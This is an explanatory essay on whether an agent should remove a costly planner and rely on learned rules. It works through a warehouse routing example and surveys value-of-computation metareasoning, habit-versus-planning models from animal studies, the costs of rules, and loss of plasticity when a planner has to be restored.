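# Removing an agent's costly planner and the option value of keeping it

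## What a planner does, and what replacing it with specialised rules means

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. It can plan, by predicting what different actions would lead to and comparing the results, or follow rules that link familiar situations directly to actions. Planning is slower than following rules but works in a wider range of situations, and many agents use both. Once the rules cover almost every situation the agent meets, the planner begins to look like a waste of resources, and someone has to decide whether to remove it.

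A hypothetical agent routes carts through a warehouse. At first it plans every trip by listing several routes from the shelf to the packing station, predicting how long each would take given the other traffic, and choosing the quickest. Because the same trips recur, the agent learns rules from them. For example, it learns to send a cart leaving aisle 12 for station 3 in the morning along the north corridor, without predicting any travel times. Eventually such rules cover nearly all the work, but keeping the planner still uses resources every day.

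Either the designer or the agent itself may decide to remove the planner. Some agents already edit their own workings. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that write new variants of themselves, each with one focused change to the running parts.

### Planner and rules

A planner is the general, slow part of an agent that predicts the consequences of possible actions and compares them. It needs a model of the world, a search over actions and a way to evaluate outcomes against the agent's goals. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* describes the standard example, tree search, in which an algorithm simulates each possible sequence of actions and adds up its value given current goals. For the warehouse agent, the model is a map with travel times, the search covers candidate routes, and the evaluation counts minutes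 to delivery.

Much of a planner's flexibility comes from the fact that these parts can change separately. If a corridor closes, the designer only has to correct the map. If management decides to save battery power instead of time, only the evaluation changes. The value of an outcome can also change for animals, as when water becomes more valuable to an animal that is thirsty (*Goals and Habits in the Brain*).

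Specialised rules are learned or programmed responses that take little computation and work in familiar situations without the agent having to predict consequences. According to the textbook chapter *Agents That Plan*, they are fast because they use memory in place of computation. Designers, learning or evolution have already determined the responses, so the agent only has to find the stored one. Planning from first principles, by contrast, can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, according to *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation*.

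However, a stored answer fits the conditions in which it formed. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that an agent relying on stored values cannot adjust to a changed environment until it has directly experienced the consequences. If the north corridor closes, a planner with a corrected map reroutes the next cart, but the rule for aisle 12 keeps sending carts north until enough late deliveries have accumulated to change it, assuming the agent is still learning.

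*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* describes a simulation of prey escaping from predators that is close to the warehouse case. Habit-driven prey had a stock of successful escape routes, all produced by a planner that simulated up to 5,000 states. The prey was more likely to pick routes that had worked better, and it followed the chosen route until it reached safety or died, without adjusting when the predator moved.

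Chess engines can be used to measure how much an agent loses by acting without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with tree search. With 400 simulations per move, Leela reached a rating of 2858 on the Elo scale of playing strength. When its network chose moves directly, without search, it reached 2292. By the usual Elo formula, the version with search would be expected to take about 96% of the points in games between the two. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to imitate Stockfish, another engine that searches. The network reached 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data.

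Both searchless players are strong but fall well short of the planner. This fits Russell's older description, in *Execution Architectures and Compilation*, of compiling knowledge into forms that are more efficient but only approximately equivalent in behaviour. The efficiency is not guaranteed, though. Ruoss and colleagues call their own networks impractically slow for computer chess tournaments, so a designer should measure the saving before counting on it.

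A planner can also check the rules. The slides *Rational Agents* divide cognition into "quick and inflexible" modules, such as the one for catching a baseball, and slower reasoning. Reasoning handles cases the modules can't, and it monitors their output and overrides it when necessary. In that design, an agent that deletes its planner also loses the ability to notice when a rule no longer fits.

### Agents for which thinking has a cost

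An agent with unlimited computing power would plan everything and have no reason to replace its planner. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian define a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility. Choosing an action takes computing time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. Their example is a chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10<sup>50</sup> times too long.

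A bounded agent is one for which thinking has a cost. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* lists time, working memory and metabolic energy among the costs for people and animals. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a robot also has to replan fast enough to avoid acting on stale observations. The statistician I. J. Good, whom Russell and Subramanian quote, described the aim for such agents as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". The value of computation applies the same idea to a single decision. It is the improvement in the decision from further thought, minus the cost of that thought.

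Russell and Subramanian prefer to judge whole programs, and call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any program could on that machine in that environment. This is the right standard for judging the removal of a planner, because removal changes the program and so affects every later decision. A program without a planner may be the best one for today's warehouse but do badly if the owners rearrange the warehouse every few years.

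### Ceasing to call, storing and deleting

"Removing the planner" can mean several things, and an argument for one of them often gets used to justify another.

The agent can stop calling the planner but keep it loaded. The rules then handle every order, though the planner could still take the next one if necessary. This saves the computation that individual plans would have used, but not the resources needed to keep the planner ready.

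Storing the planner goes further, because the operator takes it out of working memory and keeps only an intact copy, a state called dormant storage. This removes most of the daily cost. To bring the planner back, someone has to load it, update its map and check that it still runs.

Deletion means removing the planner without keeping a usable copy or an easy way to rebuild it. Only deletion can be irreversible, and storing the planner instead may use only slightly more resources per day.

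Anthropic already treats retiring a model and deleting it as separate decisions. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the company retires old models because the cost and complexity of serving models to the public grow roughly in proportion to their number. It also commits the company to keeping the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and calls this a small and low-cost step. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* records that Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 under this policy on January 5, 2026. A whole language model is not a planner, and Anthropic has other reasons for keeping the weights, including users' attachment to models and the models' possible welfare. But in both cases, storing the system takes far fewer resources than running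 it.

If the planner and the rules are software in separate files, anyone can see which of these steps the operator took. In a trained network, the two may share the same weights, so finding out whether an unused planner is still there requires testing.

### The argument against deletion

The case for caution runs as follows.

1. Planning is costly.
2. The rules suffice for the agent's present work.
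3. Conditions or goals may change in ways that the rules cannot handle.
4. The rules cannot regenerate a planner.
5. So deleting the planner gives up something that present performance does not show.

An agent that replaces its planner with specialised rules gives up the ability to plan again. The value of keeping that ability available is its option value. Few people dispute that planning uses a lot of resources, though the amount varies widely. Measurements can show whether the rules are good enough, but only for the work the agent does now.

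Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a searchless network on Stockfish's choices in ordinary chess and entered it in tournaments against five weakened search engines. It came third of six in standard chess. It came fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-rank pieces but keeps the goal, and last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king and Black wins by capturing them all. Its moves were still legal more than 99% of the time in Chess960 and about 96% of the time in Horde, so a test of legality alone would have given little sign of the weakness. But its Chess960 rating against humans and bots on an online chess site was no lower than its standard rating. The researchers suspect that this is because human players also rely on memorised openings. If so, the weakness shows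 up mainly against opponents that search.

The same experiment shows that the numbered argument relies on an unstated assumption, that the planner itself could cope with the change. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde because it searches for checkmate and Black has no king to mate, so the researchers had to use a variant engine, Fairy-Stockfish. After a change of goals, a planner with a fixed goal is worth much less than one whose evaluation the designer can edit. The warehouse planner is assumed to be editable.

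Whether anything will change depends on the environment, and some theoretical work assumes that nothing will. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) studies agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and orchestration around a frozen language model. In its main setting, every version of the agent faces the same distribution of user tasks. It treats drifting tasks in separate analyses. Assuming a fixed distribution is reasonable for proving a theorem. But if the tasks never drift and the rules already handle them, deleting the planner does no harm, so the assumption settles in advance whether the planner is worth keeping.

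The premise most open to dispute is that rules cannot regenerate a planner. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that for some agents a model of the world can be worked out from behaviour alone. Their agents have a policy, which is a mapping from what the agent has observed and what its goal is to its next action. The goals are sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, and the agent's chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible chance. An outsider offers the agent a choice between two goals and watches which one it pursues, which reveals the one it is more likely to achieve. Enough such choices yield an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the probability $P$ that a given action leads to a given state, with an error of at most

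$$\left|\hat{P}-P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a true probability of one half and an agent with $\delta = 0$, sequences of 51 sub-goals limit the error to at most 0.1. With two sub-goals the bound is 0.71, which is useless. In a small random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

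This objection is serious, but it applies to agents with very broad abilities. The warehouse rules handle the usual trips, one destination at a time, with one measure of success. The theorem gives no useful bound for a single sub-goal, and Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract even a partial model from the policy of an agent whose goals concern only the very next state. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes its whole environment, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) makes the claim without that restriction. A recovered model is also only part of a planner, so someone still has to run the extraction, supply the search and the evaluation, and test the result while deliveries run late. A safer premise is that nobody can rebuild a planner from narrow rules without considerable time and work.

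The word "planner" is also a problem, because a network may plan without being given an explicit model of the world. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined such a network, which plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They could predict from its internal activations where it would push boxes many moves later. They saw it abandon an infeasible route for a longer one, and they steered its behaviour by altering its internal plans. The network plans by their criterion, which requires it to form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences and act on them. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, likewise remarks that even action policies can be seen as implicitly containing a model.

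The definition therefore has to depend on what a component does, not what it is called. A designer who relies on labels may delete the module called "planner" but leave a second planner in the learned part, or may remove the only planner while trimming what look like rules. The warehouse example avoids this problem by assuming that the agent's planner is a separate module and that its rules make no predictions.

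### The numbers of the example

The costs of the warehouse agent are in an arbitrary unit and stay fixed throughout.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the planner loaded and ready | – | 20 units a day |
| Keeping it in dormant storage | $k$ | 1 unit a day |
| Bringing a stored planner back into use (reactivation) | $A$ | 50 units each time |
| Rebuilding a deleted planner, with the losses suffered meanwhile (restoration) | $D$ | 3,000 units |
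| Chance per day of a change that the rules cannot handle | $\lambda$ | 1 in 1,000 |

The last line amounts to one relevant change every 1,000 days on average, such as a new layout or a new instruction about what counts as a good route. In a real warehouse, the two daily costs would appear on a bill, and a trial run would give the cost of reactivation. The operator would have to estimate the cost of restoration and the rate of change, and a quiet year of good deliveries provides the least evidence about those two figures.

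## Measuring what the planner is worth today

The warehouse agent can decide afresh for each cart whether to plan or to follow the rule. Researchers call this kind of choice metareasoning, which means reasoning about which computations to carry out. In the late 1980s Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, derived a formula for the expected value of one more step of search in a game. The same idea works for any computation $c$:

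$$\mathrm{VOC}(c)=\mathbb{E}[U(a_c)]-\mathbb{E}[U(a_0)]-C(c)$$

VOC is the value of computation, $U$ is utility, $a_0$ is the action the agent would choose now, $a_c$ is the action it would choose after the computation, and $C(c)$ is the cost of the computation. The agent can't know $a_c$ beforehand because it depends on the computation's result, so the first term averages over the possible results. If no available computation has a positive VOC, the agent should stop computing and act.

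Under the formula, knowledge has no value unless it changes the decision. If the agent would send the cart along the north corridor whatever the planner found, planning that trip has negative net value, however accurate the predicted travel times.

Suppose planning a trip uses computing power and cart waiting time worth 2 units. The rules already give good routes, but the planner has a 0.05 chance of finding a route worth 20 units more. The value of planning is then 0.05 × 20 − 2 = −1, so the agent should follow the rules. If the probability rises to 0.3, perhaps because a new supplier's deliveries crowd the north corridor, the value becomes 0.3 × 20 − 2 = +4, and the agent should plan. The break-even probability is 0.1.

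These 2 units come on top of the 20 units a day for keeping the planner loaded.

The agent needs an estimate of that probability before it plans. It can get one by planning a random sample of trips and counting how often the planner beats the rule. If the true rate is 0.05, a sample of 200 trips would lose about 200 units net and give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.015, small enough to distinguish 0.05 from the break-even point.

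Designers still use this cost-benefit rule. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies it to agents that operate graphical interfaces, and points out that some of their "thinking" isn't purely internal, since the agent may have to act to get an observation.

### Judging one computation at a time

A planner usually takes several steps, and the value of the first depends on what the agent does next. The full definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore assumes that the agent continues optimally after the first computation, and subtracts a penalty for all the computation in that optimal sequence. Finding the sequence is usually harder than solving the original problem. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) calls the optimal solution intractable, but adds that some metareasoning can still be better than none.

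Russell and Wefald's solution was to value each computation as if it were the last before the agent acts (the single-step assumption). *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) makes a similar assumption for agents that alternate between planning and acting, but notes that this overlooks later opportunities to improve the plan.

Judging a planner's checks one at a time can miss the value they have together. Suppose an alternative route for a cart passes through two junctions, each independently clear with probability 0.5. If both are clear, the route is worth 20 units more than the rule's route, and if either is blocked it is worth 30 less. Each check of a junction subtracts 1 unit. If the agent checks only the first junction and finds it clear, the alternative is still worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 = −5 compared with the rule's route, so the agent follows the rule anyway. Either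 check alone therefore has a value of −1. But an agent that checks the second junction only if the first is clear gains 20 units a quarter of the time and makes 1.5 checks on average, for a net value of 5 − 1.5 = +3.5. An agent that judges one check at a time never makes the first check, so it misses this gain.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, proved that if the single-step method recommends a computation, the optimal policy also computes. The reverse isn't true. The single-step method tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change the agent's decision. A positive estimate is therefore safe to act on, but a negative one may only mean that the first computation isn't worthwhile by itself. This bias makes the planner look less useful than it is, which is a problem for someone thinking of removing it.

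Two further results from Hay and colleagues show when a negative estimate can be trusted. The first is that stopping is optimal if the single-step method would also stop in every state that further computation could lead to. The junctions fail this test, because once the first is clear, the second check is worth 0.5 × 20 − 1 = +9. The other result is a limit on the expected number of computations $N$ under the optimal policy:

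$$\mathbb{E}[N]\le\frac{\text{value of perfect information}}{\text{cost of one computation}}$$

The value of perfect information is what the agent would gain, on average, from learning the true value of every option for free. If that is less than the cost of one computation, the limit is below 1 and the agent shouldn't start. In the main example, a planner that always finds the best route provides information worth 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit, and a plan costs 2. The answer of −1 is therefore sound if the agent has to compute the whole plan at once. If it could search in steps that cost 0.1 units each, the limit would be 10, which wouldn't show whether the agent should start.

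The limit applies only to the average. Hay and colleagues describe a case where one option succeeds half the time and another succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. If the simulated successes and failures of the second option keep cancelling out, the agent keeps returning to its starting state, where running another simulation was worthwhile. It may therefore use more computation than the decision is worth, though such long runs are exponentially unlikely.

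The single-step assumption can work well in practice, even though Russell and Wefald showed that it is "untenable in general". Their program soundly beat alpha-beta, a standard search method, at Othello while examining far fewer positions. Both programs used the same evaluation function, so the advantage came from choosing what to search. Hay and colleagues also propose a less short-sighted "blinkered" policy, which considers longer sequences of computations as long as they all concern one action. It would find the +3.5 in the junction case, because both checks concern the same route.

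### When animals and people plan

Animals also choose between planning and habit, and experimenters can tell from behaviour which one they are using. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to get a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellet unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness, and test whether the rat still presses the lever when no food arrives. Moderately trained rats press much less, but extensively trained rats keep pressing, which suggests that they are acting from habit and no longer predicting the outcome.

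*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains this shift with a model of two learners. One searches a tree of possible actions and outcomes, and the other stores, or caches, a single number for the long-run value of each action. Each learner also tracks how uncertain its estimates are, and the model uses the more certain estimate for each action.

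In Daw and colleagues' simulations, the tree-search learner is more certain early on because each new experience immediately affects its estimates for every situation. But search also introduces errors, which the model represents by adding some noise for every step searched. With enough training, the cached value becomes more reliable for pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food. Tree search remains more reliable for entering the magazine, which is one step from the food. It also remains more reliable when the rat can choose between two actions that produce two different foods, because the same amount of experience is then spread over more possibilities. Rats show both exceptions, although Daw and colleagues concede that the evidence about magazine entry is weaker.

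In Daw and colleagues' model, the agent chooses which estimate to trust by comparing the uncertainties of the planner and the habit learner. Both have to produce an estimate first, so relying on the habit saves no planning. Daw and colleagues mention weighing the time and calories of further search against its benefits, but only as a possible refinement.

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, put the cost of time at the centre. In their model the habit system stores a probability distribution for the value of each action. Let $a_1$ be the action with the highest average value and $a_2$ the runner-up, with averages $\bar Q_1$ and $\bar Q_2$. Learning that the true value of an action is $q$ helps only if it changes the choice:

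- for $a_1$, the gain is $\bar Q_2-q$ if $q$ is below $\bar Q_2$, and otherwise zero;
- for any other action, the gain is $q-\bar Q_1$ if $q$ is above $\bar Q_1$, and otherwise zero.

Averaging this gain over the stored distribution gives the value of perfect information about the action. The model runs the planner for that action if

$$\mathrm{VPI}(a)>\bar R\,\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the time that planning takes and $\bar R$ is the average reward the animal has lately been earning per unit of time. The right-hand side is the reward it forgoes while it deliberates. In the warehouse, an agent that earns 4 units a minute and takes half a minute to plan pays the familiar 2 units. On a morning when it earns 8 units a minute, the same plan costs 4, and a 0.3 chance of a better route is worth only +2. A busy agent should plan less, even if its planner and its rules are exactly as good as before.

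Keramati and colleagues simulated the lever experiment with 40 and with 240 training trials. After 40 trials the model was still planning, and it pressed the lever less as soon as the food lost its value. In the longer run, the model had stopped planning after almost 100 trials, so it kept pressing at first. The test delivered no food, which lowered the average reward and brought the cached values of the two actions closer together. The first change meant that time spent planning forfeited less reward, and the second made information more valuable. Eventually the model resumed planning and its behaviour changed.

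Some independent evidence supports this. Rats in a maze pause at choice points and look from one option to the other, and they do this much less after extensive training. When the rules of a task suddenly reverse, people respond slowly while they work out the new rules and faster once they know them. However, the model predicts that decision time for unpractised people grows in proportion to the number of options, whereas experiments find that it grows with the logarithm of that number.

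The two models give different explanations for why rats with two levers keep planning. Daw and colleagues attribute it to limited data, while Keramati and colleagues attribute it to the two foods being about equally valuable, so the agent never becomes sure which lever is better. The Keramati model therefore predicts that rats will switch to habits if one food is clearly better than the other. An experiment that varied the difference in value while holding the amount of training fixed could distinguish between the two explanations.

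Both models also treat planning and habit as competing for control. *Hierarchical Action Control* calls this the consensus view and argues for studying how the two collaborate. If a planner also chooses which habit to run, counting only the trips it plans from scratch will understate its contribution.

A more practical problem is that Keramati and colleagues' model calculates the value of perfect information entirely from the habit system. They acknowledge that verbal instructions may improve the planner's information without changing the cached values, and so without changing the decision whether to plan. The warehouse agent could make the same mistake. If the manager announces that battery power now matters more than speed, the stored travel times become no less certain, so an agent that considers only the uncertainty of its rules has no reason to call the planner.

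### Whether to have two systems at all

An agent that uses its planner selectively has to choose between planner and rules, and choosing takes time and effort too. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, took this into account when they asked how many decision systems a bounded agent should have. They studied a single choice between two options and a planning problem with many steps. The best number of systems depended on how variable the environment was and how demanding it was to choose between systems. When the best number was two, one system was fast and error-prone and the other slow and accurate, much as psychologists describe human thought. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) describe this as a trade-off between the flexibility of having several systems and the time and effort of choosing among them.

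The warehouse numbers show how the trade-off works. Suppose that at an earlier stage of learning, nine trips in ten have a 0.05 chance of a better route and the tenth has a 0.3 chance. Planning every trip is worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 4 = −0.5 units a trip on average. Never planning is worth zero. Planning only the promising trips is worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 units a trip, less the cost $m$ of telling which trips are promising. In general, the present worth of having the planner available is

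$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\mathrm{VOC})\big]-m$$

per decision, before the cost of keeping it loaded. The order of the operations matters. A designer who averages first sees −0.5 and concludes that the planner is useless, although it earns 0.4 units a trip if the agent can pick the right trips cheaply. At that rate, and with $m$ close to zero, the planner covers its 20 units a day once the warehouse handles more than 50 trips.

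But if telling the trips apart costs more than 0.4 units, the agent does better with rules alone. This is an argument for a simpler agent, and it would hold even if keeping the planner loaded were free. However, it concerns how varied the agent's current decisions are, which is different from the chance that next year's mixture of decisions will be unlike this year's.

### What the rules cost

So far the rules have been free, which flatters them. In the 1980s Steven Minton studied a planning program called PRODIGY that learned rules to guide its own search, and he found that learning more of them could make the program slower. Every rule has to be checked against the current situation, including the many times when it doesn't apply. Minton called this the utility problem, and measured the utility of a rule as

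$$\text{average saving}\times\text{frequency of use}-\text{average cost of checking}$$

His program estimated this quantity for its rules and discarded those that didn't pay.

If a warehouse rule lets the agent skip a plan that takes 2 units of computation, but applies to only one trip in 1,000, it saves an average of 0.002 units per trip. If checking the rule takes 0.005 units per trip, the agent is better off without it. A thousand such rules might cover every trip, but checking them all would take 5 units per trip, more than twice as much as planning.

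Soar is an architecture that stores the results of its problem-solving as new rules called chunks, and researchers working on it found that a single rule could slow it down. In 1990 Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described "expensive chunks", whose conditions can match the contents of memory in many different ways. If a rule has six conditions and ten items could satisfy each, the program may have to consider up to a million combinations. Checking whether the rule applies then brings back the search that the rule was supposed to replace. The researchers restricted how the system could represent facts, which made matching fast but the rules less general.

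Better engineering can remove much of this slowdown. Robert Doorenbos reported in 1993 that an improved matching algorithm let two Soar systems learn more than 100,000 rules without slowing down significantly. So the utility problem is a reason to measure how long the rules take to run, but only a weak reason to expect that rules will generally perform worse than planning.

Researchers also disagreed about how many situations rules could cover. In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed "universal plans", which a planner compiles in advance to specify a response to every situation the agent might meet. Matthew Ginsberg replied in 1989 that this was almost always a bad idea, because the size of such a plan generally grows exponentially with the complexity of the domain. If a warehouse has 30 corridors that can each be open or blocked, there are $2^{30}$ situations, or about a billion. Even with two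 possible actions, there are $2^{2^{30}}$ ways to assign an action to each situation. Since $b$ bits can encode at most $2^b$ of these assignments, most of them need a rulebook of about a billion bits.

The counting is correct for most possible plans, but useful plans are unusual. A rule that sends carts south whenever the north corridor is blocked covers half a billion situations. Schoppers defended universal plans as compact caches of this kind. In the same debate, David Chapman described a program that solved Ginsberg's example, stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", by checking only the blocks that mattered at each moment.

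How far rules can replace a planner therefore depends on how regular the domain is. Rules work well in a warehouse where each closure has one obvious detour, but not in one where the best route depends on the combination of closures. Even a compact universal plan serves only the goal the planner compiled it for, so an agent with a new goal would need a new plan and something to compile it.

### An agent that learns when to plan

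Recent agents can learn when to plan. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, trained a language model whose "configurator" decides at each turn whether to make a new plan, continue an old one or act directly. When the configurator calls for a new plan, the model writes out proposed actions and the states it predicts will follow, so the same network serves as planner, world model and actor. Labiosa and Hanna have also trained a switch between reacting and planning.

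Deng and colleagues built the training data from records of another model solving problems. They had a third model mark the steps where planning was necessary and reconstruct the plans. They then improved the agent with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. On 11 sets of problems in mathematics, science, data tables and web search, their 30-billion-parameter agent averaged 71.3% correct on the first attempt. MiroThinker, another agent of similar size, reached 74.2% but generated about twice as much reasoning text.

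That comparison can't isolate the benefit of choosing when to plan, because the two agents differ in many ways. In a better test, Deng and colleagues removed the option to skip planning from the training data and left the rest as it was. Before reinforcement learning, the agent that had to plan every time generated 11% more reasoning text and scored 65.2%, compared with 66.6% for the agent that could skip planning. The saving in text is modest, and with 330 problems attempted three times each, chance could explain the difference in accuracy.

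The agent also plans most of the time. It skipped planning on 15.6% of turns before reinforcement learning and 13.6% afterwards, while its plans became longer. One possible reason is that the reward counted correct answers and proper formatting but did not penalize long reasoning, which leaves out the formula's $C(c)$ term. Deng and colleagues noticed some over-planning on simple tasks, but they did not compare the configurator's individual decisions with the best choices in hindsight. The work shows that a model can learn to skip some planning with little or no loss, in an agent that still relies on its planner most of the time.

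### Running the planner and owning it

The warehouse agent is further along, and on every usual trip the value of planning is −1. This value is not grounds for deleting the planner because, as Russell and Subramanian observe, choosing computations well amounts to having the best program only if the agent is built for a single decision in a single situation.

An agent that has stopped calling its planner already saves the 2 units per plan, so deleting the planner saves only its daily upkeep. The agent would then be unable to plan on a day when a closed corridor raises the chance of finding a better route to 0.3 and the value of each plan to 4 units. The figure of −1 is a good reason to leave the planner idle today, but the planner's option value depends on how often such days will come, which that figure doesn't measure.

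## Working out what it would take to restore a removed planner

An operator who deletes the warehouse planner may want it back when the north corridor closes. The operator could load a saved copy, let the agent learn to plan again, derive a planner from whatever remains, or have someone outside the agent rebuild it. At least one of these will usually work given enough time and money, so it is more useful to ask how much restoration costs and how long it takes than whether deletion is reversible in principle.

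Delay can make restoring a planner useless, whatever it costs. If a planner takes a year to rebuild and the agent must act within a week, the removal is permanent for that decision. Another warehouse running the same software might be able to wait the year because it loses only a little each day by relying on its rules.

### Loading a saved copy

Loading a saved copy is the easiest way to restore the planner because the planner itself still exists. In the example, this is the reactivation that costs 50 units. The copy is only usable with a machine and supporting software that can still run the file.

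An operator who still has a usable copy of the planner has stored it, even if they believe they deleted it. The copy might be an old backup or the same software running in a second warehouse. An operator can also wrongly believe they stored the planner, when no current machine can run the file they kept. A trained network may even retain an ability it no longer shows, though only testing can establish that.

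### Learning to plan again

Without a copy of the planner, the agent may be able to learn to plan from experience. The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues examined learned to plan through ordinary reinforcement learning. But the agent needs experience of situations where planning helps, and the warehouse offers few of these before the change, because the planner beats the rules on only one trip in twenty. Such situations are common after the change, but the agent will make late deliveries while it learns from them.

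The agent also needs a network that can still learn. Loss of plasticity is a trained network's declining ability to learn new things. It differs from forgetting because a network can retain everything it has learned and still be slow to learn anything new.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired its categories to make a long series of equally difficult tasks, such as telling cats from houses. Networks trained by standard methods classified up to 88% of test images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear network, and some did worse.

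Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. With a standard learning algorithm, the ant walked well until the first change and then kept getting worse. When the friction stayed constant, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. A learning agent's own behaviour keeps changing the data it learns from, even when its surroundings stay the same.

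The most useful experiment for restoration compares an old network with a new one. Dohare and colleagues taught a network to recognise five kinds of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage they also trained a fresh network on the same images. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds it became a handicap, and by the end the old network's accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh one's. An operator whose old network has become a handicap would do better to discard it and train a new one. Loss of plasticity therefore can't make relearning harder than starting from scratch, as long as the operator has the data and resources to train a new network.

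Larger networks keep their ability to learn for longer. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of each, then repeated the cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which wasn't one of the eight, and measured how quickly its errors fell. They discarded each copy and continued training the original.

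The two smallest models became slower to learn Vietnamese straight after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters began to decline only after the seventh. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted the start of the decline with

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training before the decline begins. Doubling the size of the model multiplies $T$ by only about 1.8. A model with a billion parameters should start to decline after about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This roughly agrees with earlier work that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite, in which models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. Still, the formula extrapolates to three times the size of the largest model they trained, and a couple of the models fit it poorly. The effect was also small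 enough that differences between the languages often obscured it. In models like these, loss of plasticity would make relearning slower but wouldn't prevent it.

In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) suspected that experiments with sudden switches between tasks exaggerate the loss of plasticity. They trained a network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, with new labels for each task. With sudden switches, a plain network's accuracy fell from perfect to chance after 50 tasks. When they instead blended each set of labels into the next over 50 small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Using two large steps helped but did not prevent a decline. They argue that a small change in the task moves the best solution only slightly, so training can follow it.

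These studies differ on how much gradual change protects against loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues found the loss even in a problem where the input changed one bit at a time. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found it in three of their smaller models when they mixed all eight languages from the start. The largest of the three took longer to fall below its starting point with mixed languages (475 billion tokens) than with languages in turn (320 billion). So perhaps sudden changes speed up the loss, but long enough training causes it even without them.

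Findings on timing also differ. *Can Scale Save Us* reports that larger models improve before they decline, whereas *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that plasticity loss is greatest very early in training, and worse when observations are noisy. The second result comes from simulated walking robots, which may explain the difference.

Liu and Mou's work offers little reassurance about the warehouse, because a corridor closes suddenly. The operator could imitate their method by mixing old and new trips during retraining, but that takes time. But if the agent's rules are fixed, nobody is training its network, so the network isn't losing plasticity.

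### Repairing a network that has stopped learning

Several remedies work by resetting parts of the network. Dohare and colleagues' algorithm, continual backpropagation, tracks how much each unit contributes and occasionally replaces one of the least useful with a new, randomly initialized unit. The new unit's outgoing connections start at zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does. In the image experiment, the algorithm replaced one of the last layer's 512 units about every 200 updates. It eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment, but the designer has to run it throughout training, long before anyone wants the planner back.

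A penalty on large weights is simpler, but it doesn't always work. It helped in many of Dohare and colleagues' tests. Liu and Mou found that it kept a deep image network almost perfect but failed on a simpler network and on language tasks. Designers will have to test remedies on their own networks.

Resetting the whole network restores its ability to learn, but its performance collapses until it has relearned the task. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) avoids the collapse by using two networks. One acts while the other, freshly reset, learns from recorded experience, and then they swap. In simulated control tasks, this scored about 38% higher on average during training than the same learning algorithm without resets. But those tasks didn't change, so the acting network was always competent. After a corridor closes, the agent is acting on rules that no longer work, and the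 warehouse keeps losing money while the other network learns.

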